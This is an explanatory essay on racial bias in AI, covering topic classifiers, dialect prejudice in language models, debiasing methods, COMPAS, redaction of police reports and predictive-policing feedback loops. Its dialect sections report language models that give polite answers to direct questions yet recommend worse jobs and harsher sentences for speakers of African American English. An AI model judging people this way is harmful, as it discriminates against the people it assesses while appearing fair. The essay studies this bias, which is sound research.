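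### A classifier with a label called "blacks"

Old text also preserves the categories of its time. *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI* (Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from the researchers' own software, a program that tagged news stories by topic. It was trained on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 and the topic labels that the newspaper's staff had given them, and it used Google News embeddings to represent words. It gave each story a probability for each of 600 labels, one of which was "blacks", and the researchers' tool displayed any label that scored above 0.2.

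The newspaper's staff had used this label on 22,332 articles, which made it the 52nd most common. To find out what the program had learned from them, the team used LIME, a method that makes small changes to a story, reruns the program on each version, and works out which words move the score. They tested 80 articles, with 1,000 altered versions of each. The words "racial", "racism", "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women" all raised the score.

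The researchers then chose some recent stories by hand, including two about hostility to Asian Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. The program gave the CNN story a score of 0.04 for "blacks" and filed it under health. The Fox News story scored 0.35, mainly because it contained the word "racism", so the program would have tagged it as being about Black people. The *Times* had also used labels for Asian Americans, but too rarely for them to be among the 600.

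Four more stories were about the Black Lives Matter movement, which began after the last of the training articles was published. Three scored between 0.65 and 0.77, with "Black" as the strongest clue. The fourth, a Fox News story about fundraising, scored 0.02 because it mostly used the abbreviation "BLM". Savage (2025), in *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools*, writes that the program "entirely" missed stories that used only the abbreviation, but this article is the only evidence for that claim.

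The team also ran the program on 437 articles from news outlets that serve Black communities, expecting high scores. But among the stories that passed the 0.2 threshold, those from Black outlets scored lower than those from any other group tested. The highest-scoring stories in the *Times* and in today's national press were largely about police, juries and lawsuits, while Black outlets ran fewer stories about policing and more about individuals. The label fitted what a mostly White press had written about Black Americans better than it fitted what Black editors publish for their own readers.

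All of this could happen without anyone at the *Times* writing a hostile sentence. The staff chose topics that suited the news of the day and grouped articles under them, and the program learned that grouping. Renaming the label to "Black Americans" would remove the embarrassment but wouldn't change which stories get the label. An old category is harder for readers to recognise and reject than an old opinion, because they see the stories listed under it but not the ones left out.

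Some of the evidence is limited. The conclusions about Asian Americans and Black Lives Matter come from six stories, and LIME gives only an approximate picture of how a program works. The technology is also older than current chatbots, which aren't limited to 600 labels and were certainly trained on text containing the abbreviation "BLM". But they will presumably have the same trouble with words that people start using after their training ends.

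### Covert bias against speakers of a dialect

Chatbots usually answer politely when asked about Black people. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when nobody mentions race. The researchers borrowed a method from linguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers.

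The researchers gave 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and asked what the writer was like. They separately did the same with texts in Standard American English, such as one beginning "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They then compared the probabilities each model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". In one set of tests, the two texts had the same meaning, so only the dialect could explain a difference. In another, the meanings also differed, as they do in real life, and the results were similar.

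They compared the models' associations with a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans picked the adjectives they associated with various groups. The five adjectives that GPT-2 and two other early models linked most strongly to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 studies. Across the models, agreement was highest with the 1933 answers, fell with each later study, and was close to chance for 2012.

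When asked directly about African Americans, the same models gave answers most like those of 2012. This is covert bias, a prejudice that appears in a model's judgements but not in its answers to direct questions. The gap between direct answers and judgements was widest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models that had post-training on human ratings. Their strongest associations were all positive when the question was direct but all negative for the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that this training hid the prejudice without removing it. Larger models were no better in this respect.

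The associations also affected simulated decisions. When the models matched writers to jobs, they were less likely to link users of African American English with any job. They linked the dialect most with jobs like cook, soldier and guard, and least with jobs that need a degree, such as professor, psychologist and economist. The researchers also tested the models on imaginary criminal cases, though no court works like this and the researchers don't think any should. In one case, the models were more likely to suggest convicting someone who used the dialect. In another, about defendants who had committed first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect.

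To check whether the models mark down any non-standard writing, the team tested texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors. They found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against mistakes could explain the results.

The experiment doesn't show whether the models learned their prejudice from 1930s writing or from a later source. The 1933 answers are the most negative on record, so any source of strongly negative associations would tend to match them best, including things people wrote last year. Hofmann and colleagues connect the split to present-day American society, in which people avoid racist language while still holding negative beliefs. Their word for the stereotypes, "archaic", fairly describes what the associations resemble.

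### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models newer than GPT-4, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. Annotation means attaching labels to texts, as the *Times* staff did by hand. Social scientists now often use a language model for this, asking it, for instance, whether the person in a text seems aggressive.

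Törnberg first put names typical of different ethnic groups into 211 short biographies that were otherwise the same. He then wrote 35 pairs of texts with the same content in standard American and African American English. The figures below are percentage-point differences in how often the models answered "yes", averaged over all 19 models.

| Question | Black name rather than White name | African American English rather than standard |
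|---|---|---|
| Would you hire this person? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Is this person self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |

The effects of names were mostly small. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the average gap was 1.2 points and only one model's result was statistically significant. The models rated people with Asian names as more intelligent and less confident, a familiar stereotype in American offices. Every model favoured Black names in hiring, which is consistent with most recent applicant-screening audits.

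Dialect had much larger effects. The gap for "professional tone" was 77 points, though this may not all be prejudice, since a reader can think a text breaks the conventions of American business writing without thinking less of its author. The 18-point gap for intelligence is harder to excuse, as is the 30-point gap for hiring in models that favoured Black names. These results come from only 15 pairs of texts, which each model rated many times, so the exact sizes may not carry over to other writing. But all 19 models, from nine companies on three continents, showed a hiring gap in the same direction.

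Törnberg suspects that developers corrected the bias that auditors look for. It is easy to swap "Emily" for "Lakisha" and compare the scores, and journalists have done so for years, but few people think to rewrite the application in another dialect. Post-training may add to the problem. It often relies on a reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters, and *Dialect vs Demographics* cites evidence that reward models tend to give African American English lower scores. The way people ask the question could also matter. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found a stronger bias when a model is given both versions of a text together.

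*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki, October 2026) describes a test in which four small, inexpensive models were told to pretend to be someone of a given age, race and sex. Each model was shown 600 news headlines and asked how it felt, for instance calm or angry, confident or confused. In 82 of the 84 comparisons with a statistically significant difference between Black and White characters, the models gave the Black character more negative emotions. This was also true for headlines unrelated to race. Telling the models whether a headline was true greatly changed the emotional tone of their answers, but the racial gap remained.

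In this test, the word "Black" in an instruction was enough to make the simulated person angrier or more anxious about the same headline. This is weaker evidence of prejudice than Törnberg's, because the models were playing characters and the test doesn't show that they would treat a Black user worse. It also doesn't compare the characters with real people, whose reactions to the news may differ by race too.

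### Models trained only on old text

All of these models learned from text written in many different decades, so their output can't show which attitudes are old. Some that seem old may be quite recent. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) describes models that researchers fine-tuned on books from one decade at a time, from the 1950s to the 2010s. For two stereotypes, the model trained on 1950s books showed less bias than the one trained on 2010s books. Portrayals of mathematicians as Black fell from 28% to 6% between those decades, and the association of Islam with defacing monuments rose from 22% to 48%, with a jump in the 2000s that the researchers connect to the attacks of September 2001.

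Training a model only on old text is the cleanest way to find out what that text contributes on its own, and several teams have now done this. The largest of these models in English, Levine and colleagues' talkie, was trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, patents and court decisions from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and penny novels.

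Kocur's Polish models show how such a model responds to questions about things it has no concept of. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the largest gave the year 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and treated the union as a dynastic one. The answers are fluent, and a reader who didn't already know the facts would have no reason to doubt them. A model with no concept of sexual harassment would presumably explain a complaint about it in the same way, using concepts that were in its archive.

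These models also reproduce the prejudices of their time. When Kocur began a text with "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase from the period, the middle-sized model continued with the antisemitic stereotype of the Jewish innkeeper who makes the peasants drunk. The largest model imitated a population study with invented figures, including 700,000 foreign Jews in a province that had 82,000 Jews in total. The second answer seems more dangerous because it looks like research.

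The opening phrase practically invited those replies, so Kocur also gave the largest model 2,577 neutral openings to see what it would write without such a cue. About 12% of the continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. That suggests a rate of roughly 1% across all the continuations, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate. Most of what the model wrote was ordinary newspaper prose, so a user could chat with it for some time before it wrote something prejudiced.

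Even these models don't reflect the views of a single moment. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* describes talkie as floating between periods. When asked who the president is, it may answer Herbert Hoover, who was in office in 1930, or James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. Luo and colleagues say their model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview", and separately note that its training text is mostly American and British.

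The cut-off is never perfect either. Talkie contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, both from the 1940s. Luo and colleagues' model contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, because library catalogues can date a journal by its first volume, so later volumes were included in the training data. They warn that later social values may have got in the same way, and that these are much harder to spot than a date. Levine and colleagues also used a modern model to grade talkie's answers during post-training, after which an earlier version wrote in the bullet-point style of a modern website. If anything, leaks like these would make the models less old-fashioned than their sources, so they don't undermine the finding that models learn old prejudices from old text.

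Much more of this material is becoming available. In August 2026, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues released 16.3 billion tokens of text from almost 1.5 million newspaper pages held by Boston Public Library and published between 1795 and 1930 (*Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, 2026). They hope it will improve what they call AI's "digital diet". Levine and colleagues, who had already used the same group's collection of Harvard books, warn that talkie can offend its users. Kocur's collection, mostly periodicals, comes with a statement about its content and advice not to put the models on a public website without a filter. Kocur deliberately left the prejudice in because historians studying the period need it.

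## What can be removed from data and models, and at what cost

Historians have good reason to keep the prejudice in a model of the past, but employers and hospitals want it removed from the models they use. A developer can try to reduce it when choosing what the model predicts, when preparing the data, during training, when turning scores into decisions, or, with a language model, in post-training. Later fixes tend to take less work because they leave most of the model unchanged, but this also means that prejudice can remain in it.

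### Changing the target or the data

Choosing a better target is the most fundamental remedy, because the model is no longer trained to predict the unwanted quantity. In the hospital program, adding health to the target removed most of the measured bias. But people who seldom see a doctor also have fewer diagnoses on file, so a model that predicts recorded illness will probably still miss some of their needs. An employer whose files contain only past managers' decisions has no better target to switch to.

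That employer can make some records count for more than others in training. In a standard method from the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, each record gets the weight

*w*(*g*, *d*) = P(*g*) × P(*d*) / P(*g*, *d*)

where *g* is the person's group and *d* is the old decision. The top line is how common the combination would be if decisions had nothing to do with group, and the bottom line is how common it actually is. In the worked example, the managers hired 240 of 1,000 applicants, so without any link to group they would have hired 120 from each.

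| Group and decision | Number in the records | Number if group made no difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hired | 160 | 120 | 0.75 |
| A, rejected | 340 | 380 | 1.12 |
| B, hired | 80 | 120 | 1.50 |
| B, rejected | 420 | 380 | 0.90 |

A model trained with these weights scores qualified applicants from School 1 at 0.70 instead of 0.76, and those from School 2 at 0.54 instead of 0.44. With a cut-off of 0.5, the firm now shortlists all 400 qualified people. Measured accuracy drops from 86.4% to 84%, the same as the fair rule's.

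A gap remains between the schools, so a firm with 200 interviews to offer would still give them all to School 1. The gap remains because the weights balance the two groups as a whole, including the 600 unqualified applicants whom the managers rejected regardless of group. If the firm calculates the weights among qualified applicants only, both schools score 0.60. But this requires a skills test that the firm trusts, and an employer without one can't tell how much of a difference in hiring to remove.

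Adding data can also help, provided the new data don't come from the same prejudiced raters, and developers can write some text themselves. In 2018 Jieyu Zhao and colleagues tested programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and found that they scored 21.1 points higher on average when the sentence fitted a stereotype about men's and women's jobs. Adding copies of the training text with the sexes swapped and adjusting the embeddings removed the gap on their test, with little loss on ordinary text. Swapping "he" and "she" takes only a simple word list, but nobody has a similar list that turns Standard American English into African American English. Developers also have to think of a bias before they can write text to counter it.

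### Constraining the model or moving the cut-off

Developers can also change what training rewards, so that it minimizes

average of *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ × (gap between groups)

The first part is the usual penalty for predictions that don't match the record. The second penalizes some difference in how the model treats the groups, and λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to reduce that difference. In 2018 Brian Zhang, Blake Lemoine and Margaret Mitchell tested a version of this on American census records, using a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. A second model was trained to predict the person's sex from the first model's prediction and the true answer, and training penalized the first model whenever the second did well. The error rates for men and women became nearly equal, while accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

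That is a small loss, but the constraint achieves less than it seems to if the record is prejudiced. A hiring model that perfectly copied the old managers' decisions would make no errors about either group when measured against that record, so it would also satisfy the constraint.

Adjusting cut-offs is simpler still. The organisation leaves the model's scores unchanged and applies a different cut-off to each group. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro estimated the cost in 2016 using American credit scores. A lender would keep 92.8% of the maximum possible profit if it approved the same share of those who would repay in each racial group, and 69.8% if it approved the same share of all applicants in each group. This method requires knowing each applicant's group, and it may be illegal. Since 1991, US law has barred employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment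 tests.

### The COMPAS dispute

All these methods reduce some measure of unfairness, and the common measures conflict. This became widely known through COMPAS, a commercial program that scored defendants in Broward County, Florida, on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the scores with what defendants did in the two years after they were scored. Among those with no new offence on record, the program had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of White defendants.

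Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. About 63% of Black defendants with that rating reoffended, as did 59% of White defendants with the same rating. Both sides' figures were correct, but they disagreed about which figures should be equal across the two groups.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why a program can't usually equalize both. For any group,

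FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the program rates as higher risk. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom it rates as lower risk. PPV is the share of people with a higher-risk rating who reoffend. In ProPublica's data, *p* was about 0.51 for Black defendants and 0.39 for White defendants.

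Suppose a new program had a PPV of 0.63 and an FNR of 0.28 for both groups. The formula then gives a false positive rate of 44% for Black defendants and 27% for White defendants. Closing that gap would make either the PPV or the FNR unequal between the groups. The conflict goes away only if the base rates are the same or the program makes no mistakes.

The choice of measure depends on how the decision affects people. If a higher-risk rating keeps someone in jail, the false positive rate is the share of people who would not have reoffended but are jailed anyway, and a court has a strong reason to care about it. But a judge who relies on the rating also needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant.

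The formula takes *p* as given, and here *p* comes from police and court records. If officers watched Black neighbourhoods more closely, part of the 12-point difference reflects where they looked. Adjusting the score cannot determine how large that part is.

### Hiding race from prosecutors

People have also tried to hide the attribute from the human who decides. A 2022 California law requires prosecutors to make an initial decision on whether to charge someone after reading a police report that omits race, skin colour and names. Most offices use software to black these out. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested their own tool, bc2, which uses a language model to find and replace these details. In 2025, Californian prosecutors used bc2 on at least 119,030 cases.

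The researchers collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states through public records requests. They ran bc2 on 1,067 of the longer ones and had a stronger language model look for anything it had missed, correcting the results against a sample that people had checked. A detail that the law requires to be removed remained in 3.3% of the reports. The tool also hides addresses, neighbourhoods and hairstyles, and it missed something in 6.7% of the reports when those are included. The first version had failed in 30.0%, partly because it overlooked police shorthand such as "B/M" for a Black man. The team fixed these faults using the same reports it then used to measure the improvement, so the final figures may slightly overstate how well the tool works.

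They then asked whether a reader could still guess the arrested person's race. A language model rated the clues in 1,445 reports, such as names, places, clothing and ways of speaking, and a simple statistical model used those ratings to predict whether the person was White. The table shows how often the statistical model would rank a non-White and a White person from the same county in the right order, compared with 50% for random guessing.

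| What the reader can see | Correct order |
|---|---|
| The full report | 82.1% |
| What the law allows | 70.2% |
| What bc2 leaves | 62.7% |
| Only the alleged offence, county statistics and basic features of the text | 52.9% |

A report that fully complies with the law therefore still reveals a lot about race, much of it through location. bc2 hides more than the law requires, which removes 43.1% of the remaining signal. These are best-case figures, because the team dropped the ratings for each hidden category, as if the tool had caught every instance. An experienced local prosecutor might guess race better or worse than the model.

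Some clues to race have to stay in the text. Walia and colleagues argue that a prosecutor should probably see a victim's words as spoken, even if the victim speaks African American English. The dialect experiments with language models showed that using this dialect can be enough to trigger a stereotype.

None of this measures whether prosecutors make fairer decisions. In an earlier pilot, reported in *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues found little evidence of bias before redaction began, and charging rates changed little afterwards. For a proper test, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a trial of 13,000 cases. Software would randomly assign each case to the normal procedure or to a blind first reading, after which the prosecutor would see the full file and have to explain any change of mind. The trial had ended by September 2026, when Walia and colleagues mentioned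 it without giving results.

Blinding could even make outcomes less equal. *Prosecutors, Race, and the Criminal Pipeline* (Shaffer, 2023) linked a survey of North Carolina prosecutors to their cases. Prosecutors who blamed racial bias for disparities in the justice system were less likely to send Black defendants with criminal records to prison than White defendants with similar files. In effect, they discounted records that they thought earlier bias had inflated. If the state had required equal treatment of similar files in 2019, racial disparities in its prison rates would have been 20% larger. *Contagious Discrimination* (Lu and Mungan, 2026) develops a more general theory of how biases in policing, charging and sentencing can interact even when courtrooms are blind to race.

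Those prosecutors' decision to compensate is disputable, since they were guessing how much bias had affected each file. But they could compensate only because they knew the defendant's race, and a prosecutor who doesn't know it has to take the criminal record at face value.

### Whether post-training removes bias or hides it

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) measured how post-training, which turns a language model into a chatbot, affected bias in four open models. The study combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "women have the right to equal pay", and counted how often the models failed to affirm them. The original models failed in 11.97% of cases and the chatbot versions in 9.85%, so post-training removed less than a fifth of the failures.

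Abiri and Towfigh (2026) say in *Epistemic Subordination* that such results are to be expected. They argue that training on the internet makes the majority's assumptions the model's default and spreads them over billions of settings that nobody can trace back to a source. Alignment, their term for techniques meant to make a model safe and fair, can then only "adjust what the model says without altering what it knows". They conclude that the law should regulate how companies build models, including the choice of training data, because rules about outputs come too late.

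Their essay supports the contrast between saying and knowing with legal scholarship rather than experiments. Hofmann and colleagues found that chatbots praised African Americans while judging their dialect negatively, which fits this contrast well, but their experiment covered only outputs. Researchers have since looked inside some smaller models.

The best support comes from *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), which compares small models from three families before and after post-training. In both versions, much the same internal states contributed to stereotyped preferences. Corrupting the subject of a sentence inside the model removed about as much of the stereotyped preference after post-training as before. Post-training changed the strength of the preferences by different amounts for different kinds of stereotype, but those about gender remained the strongest, followed by profession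 and race. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) similarly argues that post-training left the partisan structure of Meta's Llama 3.1 intact. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites earlier evidence that as models grow, their explicit bias falls while their implicit bias rises.

*Aligned but Blind* (2025), however, reports that post-trained Llama 3 models often failed to represent race internally and showed more bias on indirect tests than the original models. When the researchers put race-related signals back into the model's internal activity, the bias fell by 54.9%. Presumably a model that doesn't register that a prompt involves race doesn't correct for racial bias. Post-training changed these models internally and, in this respect, made them worse, much as blinding might do with North Carolina's prosecutors.

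So the claim that alignment never alters what a model knows is too strong. It is also hard to reconcile with the remedies Abiri and Towfigh recommend, which include redesigning alignment to represent the full range of human values. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that post-training often leaves stereotyped associations in place and that good behaviour on one kind of test poorly predicts behaviour on another. The studies of models' internals cover fairly small open models, and outsiders can't examine the leading commercial ones in the same way.

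What a model learns is also mixed. Alizadeh and colleagues tried a procedure that uses no human judgements. An original model labels the statements as true or false, and the procedure searches for a set of labels that are consistent and predict one another. The failure rate fell to 4.1%, well below the chatbots' rate. Some of this drop may come from the design, since a search for consistency tends to grant everybody the same right. But the more equal answers had to come from somewhere, and the model's training text contains arguments against prejudice as well as prejudice.

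Developers also shouldn't want to remove every association. A model with no information about the stereotype of the lazy Black worker couldn't recognise it in a manager's email or explain it to a student. A job applicant's concern is whether the model uses the stereotype to judge them. The newer models that no longer favour White names in hiring audits have changed in this respect, whatever associations they still contain, but the large gaps for dialect show how narrow the change can be.

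### Truthful pictures of a prejudiced past

In February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War and got Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniform. Google stopped the program from generating images of people and explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, without allowing for requests where showing a range was plainly wrong.

Abiri and Towfigh take the images as evidence of how deep the problem is, because the model had only a statistical default that an instruction could crudely override. But in this case the default would probably have been right. Photographs of the German army in 1943 show almost only White men, and a model trained on them would have drawn the same. Google's correction made the picture false because it applied a rule about the present, that pictures should show a mixture of people, to a question about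 the past.

A request for "a chief executive" is different because it isn't about who held the job in a particular year. A developer can't get both kinds of picture right by shifting the overall proportions, because the model has to distinguish requests for a record from requests for an example.

The human rights test has the same ambiguity. A model that rejects "poor people have the right to own property" may be prejudiced, or it may be describing countries where poor people lack that right. With the wording "should have the right", all four models failed much less often. Some of the failures with the first wording may therefore be descriptions of an unjust world rather than prejudice.

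### ProgressGym and values that change

Even a perfect correction would only align a model with the values of the people who corrected it, and later generations may find those values wrong too. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, worry about lock-in, in which a belief or value becomes so dominant that contrary evidence no longer shifts it. They propose that AI should learn how moral views have changed over time, and they built tools for testing ways to do this.

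The tools include 38 gigabytes of text, almost all in English, dated from 1221 to 2022. The team fine-tuned two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on the text of each century from the 13th to the 21st, and the resulting 18 models stand in for people of the time. Each model answers a questionnaire of about 5,000 items, which yields 19 numbers covering matters such as loyalty, fairness and willingness to deceive. The cosine between two such lists of numbers measures how similar two sets of values are.

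In each of the three tasks, an AI moves through the centuries in order. In "follow", it has to match the values of each century as it arrives, for a maximum score of 8. In "predict", it scores more for being close to the values of later centuries, up to 45. In "co-evolve", the AI and simulated humans influence each other. The simulated humans learn from the AI's answers and from the next century's model, and the score, again out of 45, depends on how close they come to later historical values.

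Qiu and colleagues compared an AI that simply retrains on each century's preferences with two that extrapolate. The simpler of these continues the trend in a straight line,

*p*ₙ₊₁ = 2*p*ₙ − *p*ₙ₋₁

where *p*ₙ is the preference between two answers in century *n*. If people preferred one answer in the 17th century (−1) and the other in the 18th (+1), the formula predicts +3 for the 19th, a stronger preference in the new direction. The other method fits a curve through three centuries and looks two centuries ahead. These are the scores with the training method that did better in most comparisons:

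| Method | Follow (of 8) | Predict (of 45) | Co-evolve (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on current values | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Straight line | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Curve | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Oddly, the AI that made no predictions scored highest on the "predict" test. The curve-based method scored highest on "co-evolve", but plain retraining scored almost as high (38.65) with the other training method. The team calls the results "exploratory and far from conclusive".

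The historical models are also a weak foundation because Llama 3, unlike the models trained only on old books, had already learned from the modern web before it was trained on any medieval text. When asked how God and the king are related, the 13th-century model answered that "in many monarchies" people often consider the king to be God's appointee, which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval king's subject. The researchers acknowledge that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

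Follow-up work has been modest. *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, an undated funding appeal by Qiu that raised no money, outlined plans for a public leaderboard, contests and experiments on whether talking to AI can improve people's moral thinking. Qiu has since worked on a model of how lock-in could arise.

The growing association of Islam with defacing monuments in books up to the 2010s suggests that values can change for the worse, and a method that continued that trend would strengthen the stereotype. Qiu and colleagues answer this objection to their project by saying that their approach is "strictly value-neutral" and assumes nothing in advance about the direction of progress. But two of their three tasks give higher scores for resembling later centuries, and they call those scores a "measure of progress", which assumes that later values are better, at least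 on the whole.

Qiu's better reply, in the funding appeal, is that an imperfect method of moral progress could still beat freezing today's values. This is plausible if today's values contain serious mistakes and the method corrects more mistakes than it adds. The experiments can't show that it does, because they measure how close it comes to what people later believed, whether or not those beliefs were right.

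Extrapolation can strengthen or weaken a preference that people already express, but it can't supply a new moral concept. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and think new concepts have driven much of past moral progress. For example, extrapolating from the personnel files of the 1940s and 1950s would not have produced the concept of "sexual harassment".

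## How AI outputs become the next record and shape beliefs

Researchers call it a feedback loop when a model's outputs change the data or beliefs from which later models learn. In the worked hiring example, the firm shortlisted qualified applicants from School 1 and none from School 2. If it trains its next model on those shortlists, the two schools' scores become 1 and 0, and lowering the cut-off can no longer remove the disparity.

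### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can send patrols there. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the records show 60 incidents in district A and 40 in district B, perhaps because an earlier police chief preferred to patrol A. Suppose also that, from now on, an incident enters the record only if a patrol finds it.

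If the software divides patrols according to the recorded shares, A gets 60% of them. Since crime is equal, A's patrols will find 60% of the new incidents, and A's expected share after the next one is

(60 + 0.6) / (100 + 1) = 0.6

The same is true after every later incident, so the record doesn't tend to correct itself. Anyone who checks the forecast against new data will find it right, because the patrols produced the data. If the software instead sends every patrol to the district with the higher count, only A's count can grow, and B's stays at 40.

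Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this kind of process as an urn of coloured balls, in which drawing a colour can add another ball of that colour. They show that when crime rates are equal and patrols follow the record, each area's long-run share is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the starting counts. If two areas start with counts of 60 and 40, the first area's share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. By chance, some cities would drift closer to the true share of 50% and others further away.

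A small real difference in crime makes things worse. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one region and an 11% chance in the other, Ensign and colleagues prove that the process eventually sends all patrols to the second region. This can take a very long time. On their assumptions, starting from 100 recorded incidents in each region, the second region would account for 60% of recorded incidents after roughly 14,000 incidents and 90% after more than three trillion.

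The process speeds up when old records expire, as they do in real forecasting software. In one simulation using figures from Oakland, California, each record had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on a region that should have received 56.7% of them.

Residents also report crimes, and their calls don't depend on where patrols go. If they report crime at its true rate everywhere, and the software gives their reports the same weight as the patrols' discoveries, A's share in the two-district example gradually moves towards 50%. With rates of 10% and 11%, the formula gives the region with the 11% rate 53.6% of patrols, slightly more than the 52.4% it should have. But people in some districts trust the police less and report fewer crimes, so their calls can introduce another bias.

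### Correcting for where the patrols went

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require access to the software's inner workings. The police discard some of the incidents that patrols discover, and a larger share in places with more patrols. With patrols split 60:40 between districts A and B, they discard 60% of A's discoveries and 40% of B's. Out of every 100 discoveries, 60 come from A and 40 from B, and the police keep 24 from each. The record now grows equally in both districts, as it should. Alternatively, the police can keep every discovery and give it less weight where there are more patrols.

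The table shows the expected counts for A and B, which start at 60 and 40. The counts for the correction include only the incidents that the police keep.

| Rule | After 100 more incidents | After 1,000 more incidents | A's final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols follow recorded shares | 120 and 80 | 660 and 440 | 60% |
| All patrols go to the higher count | 160 and 40 | 1,060 and 40 | 96% |
| Patrols follow recorded shares, with the correction | 110 and 90 | 560 and 540 | 51% |

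The last row still includes the old imbalance of 20 incidents, but its effect shrinks as fair data accumulates. Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on the published algorithm behind PredPol, then a leading commercial product. The uncorrected forecasts fluctuated wildly and missed the true ratio, while the corrected ones were still noisy but centred on roughly the right value.

The correction works only if a patrol's discoveries reflect how much crime there is. If officers in A search twice as many people per shift as officers in B, they will find more drugs even if drug use is the same in both, and dropping records according to patrol numbers won't correct for that. It also can't help a district that gets no patrols, because there are no discoveries to keep.

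### From the Oakland simulation to today's systems

Research on these loops began with a simulation in Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). The paper compared Oakland's drug arrests with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two largely non-White, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimated drug use was fairly even. PredPol's algorithm, run on the police data, would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of White people. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those extra crimes to its data. The algorithm assigned a steadily higher probability to most of the crime being in the places it had already picked, and Lum and Isaac concluded that such software predicts future policing rather than future crime.

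The Markup (2021) points out that the study didn't use actual predictions made for a police force. PredPol replied, as quoted in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it did not forecast drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a good answer to the Oakland figures, because a burglary usually enters the record when the victim calls. Lum and Isaac's research group responds in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that even representative data become unrepresentative once the algorithm steers patrols. This is true if patrols add to the record, but they can also deter crime. In a Philadelphia trial described in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), marked police cars cut property crime in the forecast areas by 31%, though that was only three crimes in three months. When patrols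 mainly deter crime, the count falls where they go, which would lead the algorithm to send fewer patrols there.

From 2012, Chicago police kept a "heat list" of people whom an algorithm predicted would be involved in violence, based partly on arrest data. The research organisation RAND found that the first version did not reduce gun violence, but that police were more likely to arrest people on it, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026). Those arrests could then feed into later scores. RAND's evaluation doesn't prove that the list caused the arrests, but the police did use it to decide whom to visit. Chicago ended the program in 2019.

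Stand-alone predictive policing products have mostly disappeared. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020. That same year, Santa Cruz, where the company began, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica, and a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched reported crime. SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, then took over its clients and now includes forecasting in a wider set of products. The European Union bans systems that predict crime by profiling individuals, but forecasts about places remain common.

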